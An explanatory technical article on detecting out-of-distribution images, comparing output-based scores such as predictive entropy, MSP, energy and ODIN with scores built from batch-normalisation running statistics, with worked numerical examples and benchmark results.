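# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs: batch-normalisation activation statistics compared with predictive entropy

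## The detection task and what batch normalisation stores

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird, cat and truck. If a classifier trained on it is shown a photograph of a house number, none of the ten labels fits, but the classifier must still output one, and it sometimes does so with high confidence. A detector is an additional mechanism that should flag such an input. Researchers disagree about whether it should also flag a photograph of a cat heavily speckled with noise, which has a correct label that the classifier may miss because its training pictures were clean.

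A detector can use two kinds of evidence. The first is the classifier's output. A prediction that spreads its probability over many classes has high entropy, which suggests that the classifier is uncertain. The second is the network's internal signals. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation (BN) layers, which store the average and spread of these signals during training, and an input whose signals fall far from those values is suspect. Both approaches can be post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished classifier without retraining it.

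Either way, a detector consists of a score and a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, write it as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD}, & S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{ID}, & S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

where $S(x)$ is higher for stranger inputs and $\lambda$ is the threshold. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, point out that the ideal score is a ratio: the probability density of $x$ under the foreign distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. Nobody knows the foreign distribution in advance, so every practical score is a stand-in for that ratio.

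### Two kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that the network was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. The house number shows *semantic shift*: it belongs to a class that the network never learned. The noisy cat shows *covariate shift*: the class is familiar and only the look of the image has changed. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, define covariate shift between a training distribution $p_s$ and a test distribution $p_t$ by two conditions,

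$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x),$$

so the images change but the right label for any given image does not. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the same definition and describes semantic shift as a change in the label distribution, $P_{\text{test}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y)$. On its own that formula is loose, since a test set with twice as many cats would satisfy it. For OOD detection the paper adds the condition that matters, which is that the test images show unseen classes.

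Researchers disagree about whether images with covariate shift count as OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that earlier studies either left such images out of the test or treated them as OOD. They say a detector should accept them. Zhang and colleagues agree, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and because a system that discards every flagged image would throw away predictions that the classifier could have got right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead treats corrupted ImageNet photographs as a shift to detect.

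There is a case for flagging covariate-shifted images. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier falls from 76% to 54% once such images join the test set, so a flag on one often marks a wrong prediction. Their formal definition of OOD requires a region that holds nearly all of the foreign distribution and almost none of the training distribution. Car pictures meet that test against a dataset of animals, but taken literally, so do heavily corrupted animals, because clean training photographs almost never look like that. Keeping the noisy cat in-distribution is therefore a choice based on its label. Studies differ on this choice, so a high score for the same image can count as a success or a false alarm depending on the study.

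### The datasets

OOD data also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, because their images also show specific objects. They count SVHN and Textures as far-OOD, because digits and surface patterns differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level appearance. Resemblance is harder to judge for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so the benchmark groups OOD datasets by how poorly detectors do on them and labels the more difficult ones near-OOD.

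| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 colour photographs, ten classes; 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing | ID |
| CIFAR-100 | Same format and same parent collection, 100 classes | ID, or near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 photographs of house numbers | far-OOD |
| Textures | Photographs of surface patterns | far-OOD |
| LSUN | Scenes such as bedrooms and churches | OOD |
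| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 photographs of objects, 200 classes | near-OOD for CIFAR |
| ImageNet | About 1.2 million training photographs, 1,000 classes | ID |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images with added corruptions | covariate shift |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with added corruptions | covariate shift |

The corrupted sets have five severity levels. *TASTE* (2026) describes CIFAR-10-C as 19 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, snow, contrast changes and compression, which alter low-level image statistics but largely keep the content. ImageNet-C applies 15 main corruptions, plus four held out for tuning, to 50,000 ImageNet images.

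Two flaws in these pairings can distort results. The out-of-distribution dataset sometimes contains classes from the in-distribution one, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. Resizing can also leave visible artefacts that make images very easy to detect, so they excluded the widely used resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet.

### AUROC and FPR95

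Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images as follows.

| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random ID image. With 20 images of each kind, there are 400 pairs. The sixteen OOD images at 0.50 and 0.80 each outscore 19 ID images, for 304 pairs. The three at 0.20 each outscore 12, for another 36, and the one at 0.05 outscores none. The OOD image scores higher in 340 of the 400 pairs, so the AUROC is 85%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect ranking 100%.

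FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. In the example, any threshold between 0.30 and 0.50 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images. The detector then also accepts 4 of the 20 OOD images, so FPR95 is 20%. Lower is better. Some papers, such as *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021), report the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate instead. When ID is the positive class, this is 100% minus FPR95, or 80% in the example.

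That condition matters because papers disagree on which class is positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) documented the disagreement in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, and it continues. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID as positive, as Yang and colleagues did, while *MorphSNN* (2026) treats OOD as positive, as Zhang and colleagues did. FPR95 in *MorphSNN* is therefore the share of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. On the toy scores, that threshold lies between 0.10 and 0.20, where the detector flags 8 of the 20 ID images, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 40%. Its AUROC is 85% under either convention.

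Neither AUROC nor FPR95 determines where an operator should put the threshold. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so squeezing the toy scores into the range 0.500 to 0.509 without changing their order would leave it at 85%, even though a tiny error in the threshold would then change many decisions. FPR95 uses a specific threshold, but the 95% is a convention, and whether rejecting one good image in twenty is tolerable depends on the application.

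The share of out-of-distribution inputs that a fixed threshold misses can also vary widely between datasets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier with ODIN, a detector based on the classifier's confidence, and set one threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. The detector missed 4% of Tiny ImageNet, 11% of LSUN and 51% of SVHN, even though its AUROC on SVHN was 90%. A threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 cut the misses on SVHN to 17% but raised false alarms on CIFAR-10 from 5% to about 20%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, also reports that some detectors separate normal from anomalous scores well but still raise the alarm too late.

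### From image to prediction

A CIFAR-10 image enters a convolutional network as three grids of 32 × 32 numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters over these grids. Each filter's responses across all positions form a new grid, called an activation map. Each map is one *channel* of the layer's output, so 64 filters give 64 channels. A BN layer rescales each channel, a nonlinearity such as ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the result feeds the next convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues note that the means and standard deviations of early channels mostly reflect image style, while those of later channels carry more information about content.

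After the last convolutional layer, pooling averages each map into a single number, and these numbers together form the feature vector $u$. A linear layer turns $u$ into one *logit* per class, $z = Wu + b$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities sum to one over the known classes whatever the image shows. That is why the house number always receives a label.

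### What a BN layer computes and keeps

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the BN layer to make training faster. Networks train on small batches of images. For each channel, the layer collects the activations of all images in the batch at all positions, computes their mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$, and transforms every activation $x$ in two steps:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

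The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable. The network learns one $\gamma$ and one $\beta$ per channel, so it can undo the standardisation where that helps. A batch of 128 images with 32 × 32 activation maps supplies 131,072 values for each channel's mean and variance.

At test time a prediction should depend on the image alone and not on whatever else happens to be in the batch, so the layer needs fixed values. Ioffe and Szegedy obtained them by averaging over many training batches once training was finished. Software libraries usually accumulate them along the way. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, the layer updates its running mean after every training batch by

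$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\mu_{\text{run}} + \alpha\,\mu_B$$

and updates the running variance in the same way, with $\alpha = 0.1$ by default. Dong and colleagues give a typical setting that corresponds to $\alpha = 0.01$. The difference affects what the stored numbers describe. With 0.1, the last 22 batches carry about 90% of the weight; with 0.01, the last 230 do. One pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 batches. It is therefore only roughly true that these running statistics summarise the whole training set, though the approximation should be good if the batches are random and the network has nearly stopped changing by the end.

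In *training mode*, a BN layer standardises activations with the current batch's statistics and updates its running statistics. In *evaluation mode*, it standardises with the running statistics without updating them. Song, Song and Ermon (2019) stress in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* that the output for one image in training mode depends on the other images in its batch.

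Suppose a channel has a running mean of 2 and a running variance of 4, and its average activation on a batch of house numbers is 8. Evaluation mode turns that average into (8 − 2)/2 = 3, and the deviation passes on to the later layers. Training mode subtracts 8, so the average becomes 0 and the deviation disappears. With $\alpha = 0.1$, training mode also moves the running mean from 2 to 2.6, so the next batch of house numbers deviates slightly less from it.

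A batch-normalisation layer keeps two activation statistics per channel after training, a mean and a variance. The layer pools over images and positions together, so the variance mixes differences between images with differences between parts of the same image. The layer stores no covariances between channels. Ioffe and Szegedy left them out because a full covariance matrix takes a lot of computation and would be singular when a batch has fewer images than activations. If two channels always rise together in training, the statistics don't record it, and an image that raises one and lowers the other can look ordinary when each channel is checked separately. The statistics also aren't separated by class. Frogs and trucks contribute to the same mean, so an image can be close to that mean without resembling either.

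An *output-based* detector computes its score, such as predictive entropy, from the logits or class probabilities. A *feature-based* detector uses activations from inside the network, often after reducing each channel to its mean, standard deviation or maximum over all spatial positions. On an 8 × 8 activation map, each channel's mean averages 64 activations.

This channel statistic, measured at the input of a BN layer, can be compared directly with the layer's running mean. Dong and colleagues call the running mean a "free lunch" because the trained network already stores it. For CIFAR-10, a predictive-entropy detector uses only the network's ten outputs, while a detector based on BN statistics can draw on a stored mean and variance for each of 4,800 channels in ResNet-18, a common network for this dataset.

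## Predictive entropy and other scores from the network's output

### Entropy and maximum softmax probability

The predictive entropy of an image is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class holds all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ when every class is equally likely. For CIFAR-10 that maximum is 2.30 nats. A detector flags images whose entropy is high. The score remains in common use: *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) describes ranking images by entropy as standard practice. Its entropy plots come with a close-up that by default covers only 0 to 0.12 nats, presumably because so many predictions fall there.

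Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used an even simpler score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class. A low MSP suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. The AUROC was still 90%, because the classifier was usually even more confident on real digits. A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, so badly inflated confidence can still be a useful score.

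Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from a uniform one. This equals $\ln K - H(p)$, so it ranks images exactly as entropy does, and its results were highly correlated with those of MSP. Entropy and MSP can still rank particular images differently, because MSP depends only on the largest probability and not on how the rest is distributed. Suppose a ten-class network splits its probability evenly between cat and dog for one image, and for another gives cat 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. MSP is 0.5 for both images, but the entropies are 0.69 and 1.79 nats.

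### Energy and ODIN

Both scores start from the softmax probabilities, and the softmax function has already thrown something away. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

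$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

High energy marks an image as OOD. The largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials, so negative energy, or log-sum-exp, is a smooth version of that logit. Three sets of logits show how the scores differ.

| Logits | Entropy (nats) | MSP | Log-sum-exp | Mean gap below the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 4) | 0.057 | 0.991 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| (5, 0, −1) | 0.057 | 0.991 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
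| (20, 10, 8) | 0.0006 | 0.99995 | 20.0 | 11 |

Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves entropy and MSP unchanged and halves log-sum-exp. Doubling the logits cuts entropy about a hundredfold, although the order of the classes and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. This holds in general. If all logits are multiplied by $\beta > 0$, then

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

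where the variance is that of the original logits, weighted by the scaled-up probabilities. The right-hand side is negative unless all the logits are equal, so larger logits always mean lower entropy.

Liu and colleagues showed that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit, $E(x) + \max_k z_k$. On familiar images the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so adding them cancels part of the signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 network assigns a confidence of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to an image of a house number, while log-sum-exp, the negative of the energy, is 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second. Replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 over six out-of-distribution datasets from 51% to 33%, though AUROC on house numbers fell from 91.9% to 91.0%.

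They also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the training images, because training pushes their energy down. Training does tend to do this. Each step raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others, and once the correct class leads, this directly raises log-sum-exp and so lowers the energy. But the training loss depends only on differences between logits, so two networks could have identical losses and probabilities while assigning very different energies to the same image. The loss therefore does not force out-of-distribution images to have high energy.

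ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes the softmax in another way. It divides every logit by a temperature $T$, often 1,000, before computing MSP. At such a temperature all the probabilities are nearly equal, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$\max_k p_k \approx \frac{1}{K - (K-1)\,U_1/T}$$

where $U_1$ is the mean gap between the top logit and the others, the last column of the table. ODIN therefore discards the level, as entropy does, but it measures the gaps on a linear scale on which large gaps still count.

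The linear scale helps when familiar classes resemble each other. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives dog a logit of 10, cat 8, and the other eight classes 0. A foreign image gives one class 5 and the other nine 0. Ordinary MSP is 0.88 for the dog and 0.94 for the foreign image, so it wrongly ranks the dog as less familiar. Entropy gives the same wrong ranking, with 0.37 nats for the dog and 0.34 for the foreign image. The mean gap ranks them correctly, with 9.1 for the dog and 5 for the foreign image. Liang and colleagues observed this kind of pattern in a real network: the logits for a dog were high for dog and cat and much lower for car and truck, whereas a foreign image had one large logit and the rest were about equal.

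In its second step, ODIN changes every pixel of an image by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the top softmax score, then scores the result. This tends to raise the score more for familiar images, because the score is more sensitive to their pixels. With both steps, FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 network on cropped Tiny ImageNet images fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change using 1,000 held-out images from each foreign dataset, which an operator facing unknown inputs would not have. They report that the choice of tuning dataset seemed unimportant. Several of their test sets consisted of resized images of the kind that Zhang and colleagues later excluded because of artefacts.

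### Confidence far from the training data

Entropy falls when the logits are scaled up, so an input that produces very large logits will look in-distribution. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such inputs exist for almost any classifier built from ReLU layers.

As long as the ReLUs set the same values to zero, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so its logits are $z = Vx + a$ for some fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$. This remains true if the network has convolutions, residual connections, pooling or BN layers in evaluation mode, where BN shifts and scales its input by fixed amounts.

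Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are only finitely many, so the line must eventually reach a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is row $k$ of that region's matrix. The gaps between logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The class with the steepest slope pulls away from the rest, its probability approaches 1, and entropy approaches 0. This is the doubling from the table carried on without end.

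The proof needs three conditions. First, no region's matrix may contain two identical rows, since the scores of two classes could then increase together without limit. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. Second, the direction $x$ must not produce exact ties between slopes, which is true of almost every direction. Third, the inputs must be unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

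Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. After they clipped the results to the valid pixel range, networks with standard training still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about seven in eight values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white image with coloured specks.

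Ordinary photographs from outside the training distribution give less extreme results. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80% on house numbers and 95% on its own test images, for an AUROC of 85%. The network was overconfident on the house numbers, but its confidence still helped to distinguish them from the test images. This was no longer true when the researchers altered images to mislead the network. Average confidence reached 100% on noise images altered to raise it, and AUROC fell to 3.5%, meaning that the detector almost always ranked the noise as more familiar than real photographs. CIFAR-10 test images altered to fool the network gave nearly the same result, with an AUROC of 3.4%.

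Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't avoid the problem, because a larger $\alpha$ restores the same confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, which is slightly too strong for energy. If the largest slope among the logits is positive, log-sum-exp grows without limit and the input looks extremely familiar. If it is negative, log-sum-exp falls without limit and energy flags the input. The theorem doesn't determine the sign of this slope. *Know Your Limits* (2021) extends the analysis to the most widely used uncertainty measures for ReLU classifiers and proves that they can't reliably identify OOD inputs, because confidence carries over to unseen areas of the feature space.

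A network's confidence far from its training data depends on its architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, the logits are therefore nearly equal and entropy is close to its maximum. Training can also reduce the problem for ReLU networks. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give uniform predictions on noise, including the worst noise they could find nearby, 3.4% of the clipped images received a confidence above 95%. Scaling without clipping still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem implies, but the median scaling factor needed rose to 45.

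### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A more basic problem with entropy is that a spread-out prediction has two possible causes. The image may be ambiguous, like a digit so sloppy that people disagree whether it is a 4 or a 9, or it may be unlike anything in the training set. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it won't make the ambiguous digit clear. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that researchers have used several incompatible definitions of epistemic uncertainty, based on variance, information or distance, so results that use the term may not measure the same thing.

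Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, argue that entropy is unsuitable for OOD detection because a detector that uses it mistakes ambiguous ID images for OOD ones. They say this problem rarely shows up on the usual benchmarks because their curated images are seldom ambiguous. To expose it, they built Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary MNIST and half ambiguous digits. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe how they made the ambiguous half. A generative model encodes two different digits as vectors, then decodes a mixture of the vectors into an image between the two digits. Each image gets several labels, drawn from the predictions of a group of MNIST classifiers. A filter removes images on which the classifiers disagree strongly, since these are more likely to be junk than ambiguous digits.

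Mukhoti and colleagues then trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested whether the networks could distinguish its digits from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They compared entropy with *feature density*, which marks an image as OOD when it is low. To compute feature density, they fitted a Gaussian distribution, with its own mean and covariance, to the feature vectors of each class's training images. They then measured how probable a new image's feature vector was under the mixture of these Gaussians.

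| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy gave about the same result for every network. The entropies of the clothing images ranged from low to high and overlapped with those of the ambiguous digits. Poor calibration doesn't explain this, because all three networks were about equally well calibrated on the digits.

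Feature density ranged from worse than entropy to almost perfect. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the failures to *feature collapse*, in which a network maps a foreign image to the same features as a training image, so no density estimate can separate them. This can happen because training a classifier doesn't reward preserving differences that don't help tell its classes apart. Two parts of the ResNet counteract this. Its residual connections pass each layer's input along with its output, which helps keep different images apart, and spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch small differences. On CIFAR-10, removing spectral normalisation from a network with residual connections made little difference, so the residual connections may provide most of the benefit. Feature density's advantage over entropy is also smaller on cleaner data. When the network was trained on CIFAR-10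 and the foreign images were house numbers, feature density reached 97.9% and entropy 94.4%.

Whether it is wrong to flag an ambiguous digit depends on the purpose of the flag. If flagged images go to a person for checking, it is sensible to flag a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. If the purpose is to find images that would teach the classifier something new, flagging ambiguous digits wastes labelling effort. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this second use by training a classifier on 20 labelled digits and repeatedly adding the five images ranked most uncertain by a score. The pool held 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one. With feature density as the score, the classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. With entropy, it peaked at about 50% because ambiguous digits kept ranking as most uncertain.

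Unfamiliar images can also produce low entropy. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is inevitable for a classifier trained only on its own classes. The conference version, *Position*, gives the example of a network that is trained to separate cats from dogs and then given an image of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals, the network may confidently choose one. It has learned which of the two classes fits better, so its confidence doesn't imply that either fits well. The criticism also applies to the features of such networks, and LeNet's 71.4% illustrates why.

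### Averaging over several networks

One way to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. On an ambiguous digit they should all be unsure. On a foreign image the data don't determine the answer, so they may each be sure of something different. Such a group is called a *deep ensemble*, and its prediction is the average of its members' probabilities. The entropy of that average splits into two parts:

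$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\omega[p_\omega]\big)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(p_\omega)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\omega)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Here $\omega$ is the parameters of one network, $p_\omega$ is its prediction and $\mathbb{E}_\omega$ is the average over networks. Expected entropy measures the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, and mutual information measures how much those predictions differ. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) reports broad consensus on using the entropy of the average prediction for total uncertainty, expected entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information for epistemic uncertainty.

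Mutual information can distinguish images that have the same predictive entropy. Suppose two networks each give one image a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 9. Predictive entropy and expected entropy are both 0.69 nats, so mutual information is zero. For a second image, one network is 99% sure of a 4 and the other is 99% sure of a 9. Their average prediction is still 50–50, so predictive entropy is still 0.69 nats, but expected entropy is only 0.06 nats and mutual information is 0.64 nats.

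With either network alone, the second image would pass as familiar, because its entropy is only 0.06 nats. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two images have the same predictive entropy under an ensemble, but one has higher mutual information, some members must assign that image lower entropy than they assign the other. An operator with only one network can't know in advance whether it is one of those members.

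Five small networks trained on points along a line illustrate the difference between predictive entropy and mutual information. The labels are mixed around −4 and 4, and every network has high entropy there. There are no training points between −2 and 2, so each network extrapolates differently in that gap, and its entropy can be high, low or in between. The ensemble's predictive entropy is high in both places, but its mutual information is high only in the gap.

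In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, going from a tenth of the training set to all of it reduced the average mutual information of a five-network ensemble from 0.46 to 0.05. The average entropy of single networks fell much less, from 0.32 to 0.27, which fits the view that single-network entropy mostly reflects ambiguity.

Predictive entropy sometimes detects out-of-distribution images better than mutual information does. When the training classes are rarely ambiguous, expected entropy on familiar images is low, so almost any high predictive entropy indicates an out-of-distribution image. For a five-network ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, predictive entropy reached an AUROC of 97.7% on house numbers and 92.1% on CIFAR-100, against 97.2% and 91.3% for mutual information. On Tiny ImageNet, mutual information did better, with 90.9% against 90.1%. Expected entropy does not strictly measure ambiguity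 on out-of-distribution images, because there is no correct way to divide probability between the known classes. It can still help detect these images if the individual networks give uncertain predictions.

Mutual information is also high only when ensemble members disagree, which they may not do on out-of-distribution inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks on a simple two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking half-moons. Its predictive entropy was high only along the boundary between the classes, and was low even far from the data. They attribute this to all the members generalising in the same way on such simple data. When the members agree on a confident prediction, predictive entropy and both of its parts are low, so none of these scores can identify the input as out-of-distribution.

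### Sampling predictions with random batch statistics

Training and running several networks takes a lot of computation. A single network with batch normalisation can give varied predictions with less, because in training mode each image's output depends on the other images in its batch. *Monte Carlo batch normalisation* uses this randomness at test time. It draws a random batch of training images, computes each BN layer's mean and variance from that batch, and runs the test image through the network with those values in place of the running statistics. Repeating this with new batches gives a set of predictions. The entropy of their average splits into expected entropy and mutual information as it does for an ensemble, with the random batch statistics in the role of $\omega$.

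*Stochastic batch normalisation* does not require keeping the training images. It records how each channel's mean and variance vary between training batches, fits a simple distribution to each, and draws new values from those distributions for every pass. Either method works on an already trained network and requires one pass per sample.

These methods use batch statistics without directly checking whether an image fits them. For example, a channel's batches might have a mean near 2 and a standard deviation near 2, while an image has an average activation of 8 there. If the mean stays at 2 but one pass draws a standard deviation of 1.9 and another draws 2.1, the image's standardised value changes from 3.16 to 2.86. An ordinary image with an average activation of 2 gets 0 both times. Random changes in the standard deviation therefore affect unusual activations more, which can make the passes'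 predictions differ on unfamiliar images. Random changes in the mean shift both images' standardised values equally.

The softmax function can remove most of that disagreement. Suppose two passes give an image the logits (10, 5, 4) and (20, 10, 8). The logits differ by a factor of two, but both passes give the same class a probability of at least 99%, and the mutual information is only 0.003 nats. The amount of randomness also depends on the batch size. Statistics from large batches hardly vary, so the predictions hardly differ between passes. Very small batches can change the predictions for familiar images as well.

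## Comparing one input's activations with the stored batch-norm statistics

If a network has BN layers, an operator can score an input using only its activations and the running statistics, without training images or an extra classifier. This helps when a developer releases a network without its data, perhaps because the images are private or because nobody kept them. Begon and Geurts designed several scores for this situation, which they call sample-free. They assume that the operator can read all of the network's weights and activations but has no images for tuning, whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

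### Departures from zero mean and unit spread

The scores begin with activations that a BN layer has standardised by its running mean and variance. Let $y_{c,i}$ be the standardised activation of channel $c$ at position $i$ of an activation map with $n$ positions. The next step takes the mean and standard deviation of these values over the positions:

$$M_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_{c,i}, \qquad S_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i} (y_{c,i} - M_c)^2}$$

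Begon and Geurts expect $M_c$ to be near 0 and $S_c$ near 1 on familiar images. They average the squared departures from those values over all $C$ channels of all BN layers:

$$\text{DMS} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c M_c^2, \qquad \text{DSS} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c (S_c - 1)^2$$

A variant called DMS-AOS squares each activation before averaging over positions, so each channel contributes the mean of $y_{c,i}^2$, which equals $M_c^2 + \frac{n-1}{n}S_c^2$.

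Suppose two channels each have a running mean of 2, a running variance of 4 and a 2 × 2 activation map. For one image, channel A's activations are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and channel B's are all 2.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised activations | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| $M_c$ | 0.5 | 0 | |
| $S_c$ | 1.29 | 0 | |
| Contribution to DMS | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Contribution to DSS | 0.085 | 1 | 0.54 |
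| Contribution to DMS-AOS | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

Channel B is suspiciously flat. The flatness raises DSS, doesn't affect DMS, and lowers DMS-AOS, which makes the input look more familiar. This is a flaw in DMS-AOS. The running variance makes the average of $y^2$ on the training data about 1, so a value near 0 is as odd as a value of 3, although Begon and Geurts expect familiar images to have small values. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, images of house numbers almost always had a lower DMS-AOS than CIFAR-10 images, giving an AUROC of 4.7%.

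Another variant, DSS-EXT, counts extreme channels instead of measuring how extreme they are. If a channel's standardised activations were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, $(n-1)S_c^2$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. DSS-EXT is the share of channels for which this quantity falls in the top or bottom 5% of that distribution. On an 8 × 8 map, a channel counts as extreme when $S_c$ is below 0.85 or above 1.14. On a 32 × 32 map, the limits are 0.96 and 1.04. Counting prevents a few very extreme channels from dominating the score.

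Under these assumptions, about 10% of channels should be extreme for a familiar image. Begon and Geurts plot DSS-EXT for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, and the values range from roughly 0.5 to 1, even for training images, so the activations are clearly not independent normal draws. Neighbouring positions in a photograph resemble each other, and a picture of open sky varies much less than a picture of leaves. DSS-EXT can still rank images usefully if unfamiliar images have even more extreme channels, but its threshold can't come from the chi-squared distribution.

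### Using only the input normalisation

Preprocessing usually standardises an image's red, green and blue values using the training set's means and standard deviations. Begon and Geurts treat this step as one more BN layer, with three channels, and compute the same scores on it alone. They give these scores the prefix IN, as in IN-DMS. The IN scores depend only on an image's overall brightness, colour and contrast, not on the network.

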